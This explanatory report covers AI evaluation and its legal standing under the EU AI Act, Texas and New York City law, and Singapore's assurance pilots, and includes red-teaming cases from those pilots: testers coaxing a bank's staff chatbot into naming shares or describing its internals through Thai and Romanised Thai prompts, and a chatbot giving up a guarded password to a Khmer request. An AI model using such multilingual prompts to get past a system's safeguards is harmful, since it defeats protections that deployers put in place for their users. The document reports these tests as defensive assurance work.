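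Public results have the same problem on a much larger scale. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects about 100,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Its tool traces each score to the benchmark subset and metric behind it. For example, it shows that a claimed GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, is accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. A reader who saw only "MATH" could easily compare that score with one from a different set of questions.

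For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the records lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers. When a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsider supplied the settings in 16.6% of cases and the developer in none. Some settings may have been in the original reports but lost when people or software added them to the database, so the figures describe the available records better than what testers originally wrote down.

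Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These differences don't show who was right, because changing the harness or settings can change a score substantially. But if two models' scores are a few points apart and each was reported only by the model's own developer, a buyer has no good way to tell whether a second tester would also find a gap.

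## The legal weight of tests and standards

Regulators and judges need rules about what a company's test results are worth, and those rules differ a good deal from place to place. In New York City, the employer whose classifier shortlisted 30% of women and 50% of men may have to publish the ratio of those rates, 0.6, but the city's audit law would not stop it from using the classifier. The Texas AI law does not treat unequal results alone as proof of discrimination, and it protects companies that discover their own violations through testing. In the European Union, the classifier's supplier can gain a legal advantage by following an official standard, but the only one available so far covers how the supplier manages quality.

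### How the presumption of conformity works

EU product law divides the work of regulation. Legislators set broad requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. For AI, most of this work falls to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose joint committee brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society. A standard acquires its legal effect in four steps:

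1. The European Commission asks for a standard and lists the legal requirements it should cover.
2. The committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies consult the public and vote.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

After the fourth step, it becomes a harmonised standard, and authorities must presume that a product that meets it also meets the legal requirements it covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove compliance. Using the standard remains voluntary, but a company that shows compliance in another way has to make the whole case itself.

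The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. For example, neither the company nor an authority could prove from the chatbot's score of 490 out of 500 whether its true rate of safe answers was above 97%. A presumption of conformity can therefore decide such a case without another test.

An authority can rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act, so it is also a crosswalk, but one with legal consequences. The presumption applies only to the AI Act, so a rejected job applicant could still sue under equality law.

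For some systems, standards also affect who assesses compliance. Article 43 of the Act lets the provider of a hiring system assess its own compliance. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do so only if they have applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications written by the Commission. Otherwise, an outside body must assess compliance. The contents of a standard are especially important when applying it can remove the need for an outside assessment.

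### EN 18286 covers management

EN 18286:2026, "Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes", was the first AI Act standard to complete all four steps. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision 2026/2274. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems and need to set up and maintain a quality management system.

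A quality management system is a company's set of written policies, procedures and responsibilities. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider to include, among other things, procedures for managing data, reporting serious incidents, and testing the AI system before, during and after development. The testing procedures must state how often to test.

Under the standard, testing is therefore something a company must organise. If the classifier's supplier has a good written procedure for measuring bias, follows it every quarter and keeps the records, an authority would have to presume that the supplier's quality management complies with the Act. If those records show that the classifier shortlists women at 0.6 times the rate of men, the presumption doesn't make that result acceptable, or even relevant to the standard's main subject, which is how the supplier runs its business.

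The European Commission's formal request for standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, but quality management is in Article 17, among the provider's duties. So in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standard, adamleonsmith wrote only that the standard would "hopefully" confer a presumption for Article 17. Now that the Commission has published the reference to the standard, companies will probably rely on it for that purpose. A quality management standard does not, on any reading, create a presumption that a system is accurate or robust, which Article 15 covers.

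Companies can't get the same benefit from ISO/IEC 42001. The European Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. A supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't shift the burden of proof.

### Accuracy, robustness, bias and cybersecurity

The standards closest to what testing toolkits measure are still unfinished. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard and the rest as under development. The table gives the last stage that standards bodies had announced for each draft.

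| Subject | Draft | Last announced stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July 2026, public consultation expected in September |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July 2026, public consultation expected in September |
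| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |

The dates for the last four come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* records that the draft cybersecurity standard entered consultation on 7 May, about eight months later than originally planned.

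Accuracy and robustness used to share one draft. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a listing from Serbia's standards body, shows that comments on it closed on 6 January 2026. By July, transparency had taken that draft's part number, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a summary from Luxembourg. The German standards institute now lists accuracy and robustness as separate projects, with accuracy as Part 4 in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and robustness as Part 5 in a second DIN entry. The committee has comments on the earlier text to work from, but both subjects appear to be well behind cybersecurity.

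Even when these standards arrive, they may contain few numbers. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy draft will offer terminology, requirements and guidance and is "not specific to any particular sector". The combined draft similarly had high-level requirements and a method for adapting them to particular uses. A provider that followed such a standard would probably still choose its own threshold, though it might have to justify the choice. Until the standards arrive, a score from a tool such as COMPL-AI has no official standing under Article 15.

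The bias draft could have a larger effect, because its title refers to "measures and requirements for managing bias". If it favours one fairness metric over another, a committee of experts will have made a policy choice that affects people outside the committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised the secrecy of this sort of work with the Commission on 27 November 2026. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in March 2024, in a case about toy safety, that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. That ruling helps people read finished standards, but is less useful for finding out who argued for which metric during drafting.

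### Why the high-risk rules moved to 2027 and 2028

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 with a new deadline of August 2025, and they missed that too. Most high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to meet requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without the standards that were supposed to explain them in technical detail.

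Legislators responded by delaying the rules. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the standards were late and member states were slow to set up authorities and assessment bodies. The rules for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, were delayed by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028.

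In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support, with these dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead, so the rules will begin on schedule even if the accuracy standard is still a draft. EN 18286 was published in the Official Journal three months after its adoption. A standard adopted in September 2027 that took equally long would gain its legal effect after the hiring rules had begun. If standards bodies don't deliver a standard, Article 41 allows the Commission to write common specifications that carry the same presumption.

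The postponement has a reasonable defence. Without standards, a small supplier might pay lawyers and engineers to guess what the Act requires, then pay them again when the official answer turned out to be different. But the burden of waiting falls mainly on other people. Someone who applies for a job in 2027 will have less protection than the original Act promised. Some applicants will wait longer for that protection because, as Orrick notes, a system already on the market before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. A supplier that releases its classifier in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside those rules for years by leaving it largely unchanged, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

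Companies supply many of the experts who write standards and also benefit when the law waits for those standards. This gives them an incentive to delay, which is a bad arrangement even if nobody has stalled deliberately. Fixed dates for the law to apply weaken that incentive, provided that legislators don't move them again.

The Omnibus also tries to reduce duplication. Makers of some products, such as stroke-detection software, have to satisfy both the AI Act and EU medical device law, so the Commission must now ask for standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. These joint standards will build on the ordinary AI standards, so delays to those could delay the joint ones too. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies meet the quality management duty in a simplified way, which only the very smallest firms could do before.

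### Evaluations under the code of practice

General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any, according to European Parliament Research. Article 55 of the Act still requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, signed it that summer, but Meta refused.

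The safety and security chapter of the code is much more specific about evaluation than the Act. For each systemic risk, a signatory must assess what the model can do or tends to do, using suitable methods such as benchmarks, red teaming, or studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. Some testing must be open-ended, to give testers a chance of finding behaviour they didn't expect. The evaluations must be reproducible and have internal and external validity.

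Testers must also make a serious attempt to bring out the model's abilities, with tools and settings that match those available to a realistic attacker. A harness that discards the model's reasoning, like the standard one for ARC-AGI-3, would be a poor choice.

Signatories need independent outside evaluators in addition to their own, with two exceptions. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already shown to have acceptable risks. It is also exempt if it has made a real effort to find qualified evaluators, for example through a public call, and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are scarce.

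Under the code, the company sets its own threshold, as a bank does for its default model, rather than meeting a fixed pass mark. It defines tiers of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and decides which tiers are acceptable. But it also explains its reasoning to a regulator, in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may see only a summary of the report.

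Following the code helps a company demonstrate compliance but gives it no presumption of conformity. If the AI Office doubts an evaluation, the company can't answer simply by pointing to its signature. A company that hasn't signed has to show by other adequate means that it complies.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

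The power to run its own evaluations may prove the most important of these. A regulator that receives only a company's report can ask why a test was left out, but it can't easily learn what the test would have shown unless it has access to the model. That access is little use without people who can run the tests, so the Omnibus preamble calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

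The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's responsibilities. The Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, as well as those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If such a system needs a third-party assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that assessment. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system, the Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it declines.

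Testing can matter legally even when a law doesn't mention a metric. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this, as well as general image generators if such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A provider can hardly know whether such output is reproducible without testing whether the system will produce it.

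According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. It doesn't specify what reduction is sufficient, so a provider whose filter stops 999 attempts in 1,000 has useful evidence but no guarantee that its safeguards are adequate. Testing could itself break the law, since producing child sexual abuse material is normally a crime. The preamble therefore says that the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red teaming and evaluation where national law provides a defence.

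### Texas protects companies that find their own violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, uses tests in another way. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing a system with the intent to incite self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. After receiving notice, a company has 60 days to correct a violation. A violation that can't be corrected carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

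Lawyers often describe the Act as offering a safe harbour to companies that follow NIST's framework. The text is narrower than that. Section 552.105 protects a defendant that "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or anybody else who believes a violation has occurred
- through testing, including adversarial testing or red teaming
- by following guidelines from state agencies
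- through an internal review process, if the defendant also substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk

Following NIST's guidance is only a condition of the fourth route, and the company must still have found the violation to have a defence. The Texas defence based on testing doesn't require a framework. Ohio's 2018 data security law comes closer to a true safe harbour, because a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework.

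In Texas, the record of a system's faults that a company creates by running a red-team exercise can protect the company. This removes one reason not to test, since a cautious lawyer might otherwise prefer that no such record existed. The attorney general can also demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and a description of the system's known limitations, and a company that has never tested anything will have little to provide.

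Read literally, the defence depends on discovering a violation and doesn't mention fixing it, although a court might well be unsympathetic to a company that found a serious fault and carried on. "Substantially complies" is also hard to apply to NIST's profile, a list of 212 suggested actions that NIST never meant as a pass-or-fail test. Whether a company that has done 150 of them qualifies may depend on which ones a judge considers important. And because the profile deals with generative AI, an employer with an ordinary classifier would do better to cite another framework, such as the main AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

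The defence may not matter much for this employer. The Act prohibits intentional discrimination and provides that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent. A ratio of 0.6 could lead the attorney general to ask questions, but it wouldn't establish a violation. Proving intent would require other evidence, such as an email in which a manager asked for a tool that would screen out women.

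### New York City requires a ratio and sets no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 directly requires testing. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500 and rise to up to $1,500 for later violations, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

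The city's consumer and worker protection department specified the calculations. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the impact ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but without the 0.8 threshold. The auditor must calculate it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a gap that the separate figures miss, as in this invented example:

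| Selected | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| Both groups together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1 for both sex and race, but the tool selects Black women and white men at two-thirds the rate of Black men and white women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This works well if the employer interviews about half the applicants and badly if it interviews very few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median. The published audit will show an impact ratio of 1, which means the two groups have equal rates. The ten highest scorers could still all be men, in which case an employer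 that interviews only ten people would interview no women.

The rules also limit what a ratio can show in other ways. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the ratios don't cover age or disability. An employer can rely on an audit that combines data from several employers if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. A tool might have a ratio of 0.9 in the combined data but 0.6 at one company with unusual applicants or settings.

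Most importantly, Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio that a tool must meet. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without breaking that law. The employer may still be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant's lawyer start a case. Any effect Local Law 144 has therefore comes from embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits under other laws, which also give an employer with a bad result a strong reason not to publish it.

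### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

In the law's first months, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These figures can't prove that many employers are breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one consideration among many can conclude that the law doesn't apply, and it doesn't have to announce that conclusion. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has one outside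 the law's scope, or is breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools, which is unknown. If 5% did, or about 20 employers, the 18 reports would mean that 90% of them complied, but if half did, the rate would be about 9%. Missing notices are even harder to interpret, because employers may instead send them to candidates by post or email, and students checking websites wouldn't see those.

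Under either explanation, low publication rates show that the law gave the public very little information. This matters because publication was the law's main way of holding employers to account.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but this does not show that hiring tools in New York are mostly fair, because employers had both the motive and the discretion to publish selectively. Suppose 100 employers have audits, half with ratios above 0.8 and half with ratios below it. If 15 of the first group and one of the second publish, 94% of the published audits will show ratios above 0.8, although half of all the tools fall below it. The actual rates are unknown.

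Interviews support the idea that scope was a large part of the problem. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found that unclear definitions had left auditors, software suppliers and employers to settle among themselves much of what the law meant, and that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, but they do explain how an employer could avoid publishing an audit without deciding to break the law.

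### The comptroller checked the same companies again

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department's enforcement of the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the right department. Two complaints are therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants also had to know that a tool had assessed them before they could complain, and they would learn this mainly from notices that few employers seemed to post.

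In the audit, the comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies that the department had reviewed. They found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one instance of non-compliance. Because the companies were the same, the difference must come from how the two teams examined them and what each was prepared to count.

The comptroller identified 17 instances of potential non-compliance but did not establish that these were actual violations, and one company could account for more than one instance. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight recruiters give its output, which an inspector usually can't learn from a website. The department has the authority to ask, so an inspector could request the instructions that recruiters receive and a sample of past decisions, then check how often the company interviewed someone with a low score.

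Both studies examined whether employers published audits. Neither retested the hiring tools, so they offer no independent evidence of how biased the tools were. A city could require every employer that uses scoring software to register it, including those that consider themselves exempt. Researchers would then know how many employers to compare the 18 with.

### Bills before Congress

No U.S. federal law requires outside evaluation of frontier AI models, the most capable ones. Several proposals would require it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and all three would leave stronger state laws in place.

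| Proposal | Main provision on evaluation or standards |
|---|---|
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The government would arrange evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards |

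Under the MONITOR Act, a test result could determine whether a company may sell its product, as it can for a medical device. The regulator would then need a defensible threshold for dangerous capabilities, and developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement behind it. The SAFE AI Act addresses access more directly, since evaluators inside a company could see tests left out of published reports. It would also make developers liable for certain unintended harms their models cause to others, which would give them a financial reason to look for faults. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

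Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would assign the work to the Energy Department. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in the department's testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

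## How companies use toolkits

Until the EU's high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027, many companies can decide for themselves whether to test an AI system and what to do about a bad result. Some of the most detailed public evidence about those decisions comes from Singapore, where the AI Verify Foundation has paired companies with outside testers since February 2025 and published accounts of their work.

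### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

The first round was the Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), 17 organisations, including banks, a hospital and an airport operator, each submitted a generative AI application to one or two of 16 testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations were in Singapore. Every application had to be in use or intended for use, and the testers examined the whole application, not just the language model inside it. Twelve of the applications were for the organisation's own staff and five were for outsiders.

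| What the organisers counted | Applications, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate or incomplete output among the main risks | 15 |
| Unfair bias among the main risks | 5 |
| Testers used red teaming | 7 |
| Testers used standard benchmarks | 5 |
| Testers struggled to find or create suitable test data | 13 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security rules got in the way | 5 |
| Testers struggled to get repeatable results | 3 |

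Testers used benchmarks for general risks such as toxic content. A benchmark can't show whether a chatbot answers questions correctly from a company's own documents, so testers also needed data specific to the application. Few organisations had such data ready. Some testers generated artificial questions, and others asked experts to label historical records.

Choosing a metric also took expert help. One common metric, "faithfulness", compares a summary with its source, but it has two versions. The stricter version checks that the source supports everything in the summary, while the other checks only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a medical report describes two polyps and the summary adds that the patient takes aspirin, which the report never mentions, the summary fails the stricter version but passes the other. A manager who saw only a high faithfulness score wouldn't know which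 version had been used.

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris said running tests and computing numbers was "the easy part", and knowing which tests to run and how to interpret them was hard. These decisions took so much time that most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total.

A few hundred cases will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault occurs with probability p on each prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n prompts is

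1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test with 300 prompts has only a 3% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in 10,000 prompts. Catching such a fault with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts. A guest article in the pilot's report, by a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, wrongly states that about 10,000 would be enough. The formula gives a 63% chance for 10,000 prompts, so a company that planned its tests on the published figure would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the fault.

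The pilot is good evidence of how a group of willing companies tested their applications. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see any test results, so the pilot does not show how well the applications performed.

### Right advice from wrong facts

One pilot project shows why testers sometimes need to look inside an application. Changi General Hospital had built a tool that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends follow-up under a published medical guideline. The hospital already scored the quality of the summaries automatically but wanted to know whether the scores were reliable.

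The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how the consulting firm SoftServe checked whether the tool had correctly extracted eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, and then separately checked the recommendation. Medical experts had supplied the correct answers for about 100 past reports.

Sometimes the tool got a fact wrong and still gave the right recommendation, because several criteria can lead to the same advice. A test of the recommendations alone would have counted these cases as successes. The same mistake could produce bad advice for a patient whose other results were different.

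The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential, but they disclosed that 100 reports could not represent the variety of real ones. They suggested that predicting accuracy in actual use would require about 1,000. The exercise took roughly 30 hours, less time than most of the pilot's other work, but a test of 1,000 reports would need far more of the experts' time.

### A hiring tool, from risk to release

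The pilot led to a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which began on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). By May 2026, the organisers had counted 30 tested applications in 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*, 2026). That total includes the pilot's applications, since the AI Verify Foundation's *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from the pilot and 13 newer ones.

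The sandbox described in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) differs from the regulatory sandboxes in the EU AI Act. The company and its tester must publish some details of their method but can keep the results private. Regulators may observe, but a company can decline to involve them. Participants receive no certificate, and no assurance that their application is lawful.

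The AI Verify Foundation's *SAVOS, the Agentic AI Hiring Ally* describes the risks considered in one of the newer projects and the changes that resulted. impress.ai sells Savos, recruitment software that scores CVs, interviews candidates by chat and lets recruiters write their own prompts for assessing people. Because the chat interviewer works without human supervision, the company and its tester, Asenion, worried that it might invent facts, produce offensive content, leak data or be manipulated. Their main concern about the scoring features was bias.

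Asenion attacked the interviewer with hostile prompts. A language model graded the responses, and people could overrule its grades. For each type of risk, Asenion stopped at the first successful attack and rated the risk as high. If no attack succeeded, it continued until it could be 95% confident that at most 1% of attacks would succeed, which takes 299 failed attacks in a row by the formula above.

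The rule is strict and saves time, but a tester who stops after one success has little idea how common the weakness is, which makes it hard to tell later whether a repair has worked. The 1% limit also applies only to attacks like those the tester tried, and a new kind of attack might succeed every time.

To test for bias, Asenion took artificial CVs from a library of 50,000 and calculated the impact ratios that New York City's audit law requires. It then repeated the test with artificial candidates in the same proportions as Singapore's population. The case study treats bias as a "hard gate", meaning that any failure counts as high risk, but it doesn't give the ratio that would count as a failure or the ratios that Savos achieved.

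The published decisions concern how impress.ai will develop its software from now on. Its staff have taken AI training, proposals for new features now describe the risks, and new models must pass risk checks before use. The case study doesn't report whether any test result delayed or changed a release of Savos. An employer considering Savos can learn that impress.ai tests for bias, but would have to ask the company for the results.

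The two companies spent about 220 hours on the project over four months. Nearly a third of that time went on configuration and connecting their systems, partly because testers could reach the interviewer only by logging in as a user. Anyone planning to commission outside tests could save money by building in tester access from the start.

Asenion, then called Fairly AI, had tested another hiring tool in the pilot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes a method based on ISO/IEC 42001, in which the firm identifies risks, applies controls and then tests those controls to see how much risk remains. The standard supplied this procedure but has no fairness metric. The metrics were again impact ratios by sex and race, of the kind that a city's hiring law requires. Companies can combine frameworks this way without a crosswalk, as long as they are clear about what each one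 contributed.

### What a staff chatbot gave away

Companies in the sandbox seldom publish failures, but KBTG, the technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank, did. Its chatbot, Jingjai, answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. The bank's team had expected a routine check, an IMDA official told GovInsider (*Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026).

The testing firm Vulcan combined 11 threats with 29 attack techniques and four ways of writing: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. This gave 1,276 test cases. The AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* reports several failures:

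- A tester asked in Thai for a fortune-cookie message that included the best shares to buy, and the chatbot named specific shares. Its designers had meant it to give no financial advice.
- When a tester asked in Romanised Thai how it prepared its answers, the chatbot began to describe its internal workings, which could help an attacker.
- The chatbot showed bias against people from rural Thailand compared with people from Bangkok, although it handled better-known sensitive subjects well.

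Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but Vulcan found that the chatbot often hadn't understood the question. This partly explains its low rate of harmful answers, so a chatbot's safety score needs to be reported with a measure of comprehension.

This comparison was possible because Vulcan used the same attacks in each language. GovInsider also describes a red-teaming exercise that IMDA held in January 2026, in which a chatbot had to guard a password. The chatbot refused to give hints in English but revealed the password to a tester who wrote in Khmer. However, the English and Khmer requests were for different things, so the wording may have mattered as much as the language.

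The case study recommends stronger controls and closer monitoring, but doesn't say whether the bank withdrew or changed the chatbot. It also omits the success rates, so outside readers can't tell whether the chatbot gave financial advice once or regularly.

### The right test on the wrong group

A company can calculate a fairness metric correctly and still miss a disparity. Pymetrics, which makes software for screening job applicants, checked its results by pooling applicants across all employers and positions, and found no disparity large enough to attract legal scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reports that a team led by Stanford researchers then analysed 1,746 positions separately and found adverse impact under the four-fifths rule in about one in ten.

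An invented example shows how both results can be true.

| | White applicants accepted | Black applicants accepted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 |

The pooled ratio is well above 0.8, but a Black applicant for the first job gets no benefit from the higher acceptance rate for the second. Fortune notes that the researchers did not dispute the company's arithmetic. They argued that the company should not have pooled the jobs, because American discrimination law applies the four-fifths rule to each position.

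Chance could explain some of the low ratios, because a few are bound to appear among 1,746 positions, especially those with few applicants. But according to eWeek's *Stanford Study*, the affected positions accounted for 26% of Black candidates, which means many of them must have attracted large numbers of applicants. Chance is therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern.

eWeek adds that 156 employers shared 42 models, and that a candidate whom one employer rejected was more likely to be rejected by another employer using the same algorithm. An employer that tests only its own hiring can't detect this. The data are older than the recent boom in AI hiring tools, so the percentages may not describe current products, but any company that pools its results can make the same mistake.

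### What practitioners say about their own work

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) gives a broader but older view, based on a workshop, interviews and other meetings with more than 60 companies. Many of them assessed an AI system several times, at different stages of its life. They also reported recurring difficulties in getting information from the outside firms that had built their models, anticipating all the risks, and telling whether they had reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

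The last difficulty is again setting thresholds, which Berrick attributes to the subjectivity of some risks, the lack of standard metrics, and uncertainty about the conditions in which a system will operate. Some companies also used one assessment for several "comparable" systems, without a clear rule for which systems were comparable. For example, an employer might reuse its assessment of a tool for shortlisting engineers when it buys one for shortlisting nurses, even though the applicants and relevant qualifications differ.

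Yang and colleagues compared ten governance platforms. Eight offered automatic testing of models and seven offered assessments against laws or standards, but only five offered both. VerifyWise charged $799 a month, while Collibra charged $170,000 a year, a price few small firms could afford.

The 12 practitioners who tried PASTA, the researchers' own tool, found it demanding to describe their systems but said the exercise made them think about design and documentation. They were also confident that they could identify legal risks from the tool's reports, but this is weak evidence that they identified the right ones, because the tool's scores agreed only moderately with experts' scores.

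This evidence doesn't show what share of companies test their systems before release. The companies in Singapore volunteered, and many of those Berrick consulted belonged to a network concerned with privacy, so both groups probably take testing more seriously than most companies.

### Checks that can stop a release

A company that tests once may not notice when a later change makes its system worse. Software teams usually release changes through a pipeline, a series of automatic steps that build a new version, test it and put it into use. A team can add a check that stops the release when a result falls short. The 43 checks that Paul and Nandy wrote for the EU AI Act work at three points in such a pipeline:

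1. Before release, 15 checks cover the records of where data came from and the register of risks.
2. At the point of release, 14 checks cover resistance to attack and bias in the system's output.
3. While the system is in use, 14 checks cover human oversight and logging.

Each check stores its result under the relevant article of the Act. For robustness, the software calculates the pass mark like this:

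required rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerated drop)

The provider takes the claimed rate from its own technical documentation and the floor from a published benchmark or, eventually, an official standard. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, and the provider tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and uses a floor of 85%. A new version must then resist at least 92% of attacks, or 184 out of 200, before the provider releases it.

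If the provider had claimed only 88%, the required rate would be 85% and the same version would pass. A provider can therefore make it easier for its releases to pass by claiming less, until the required rate reaches the floor. Paul and Nandy's software records all three numbers, so an auditor can object to a suspiciously low claim. They also point out that changing a threshold only requires a change to the configuration. This makes it easy to adopt a new standard, but it also makes it easy for a manager to lower the threshold to meet a deadline.

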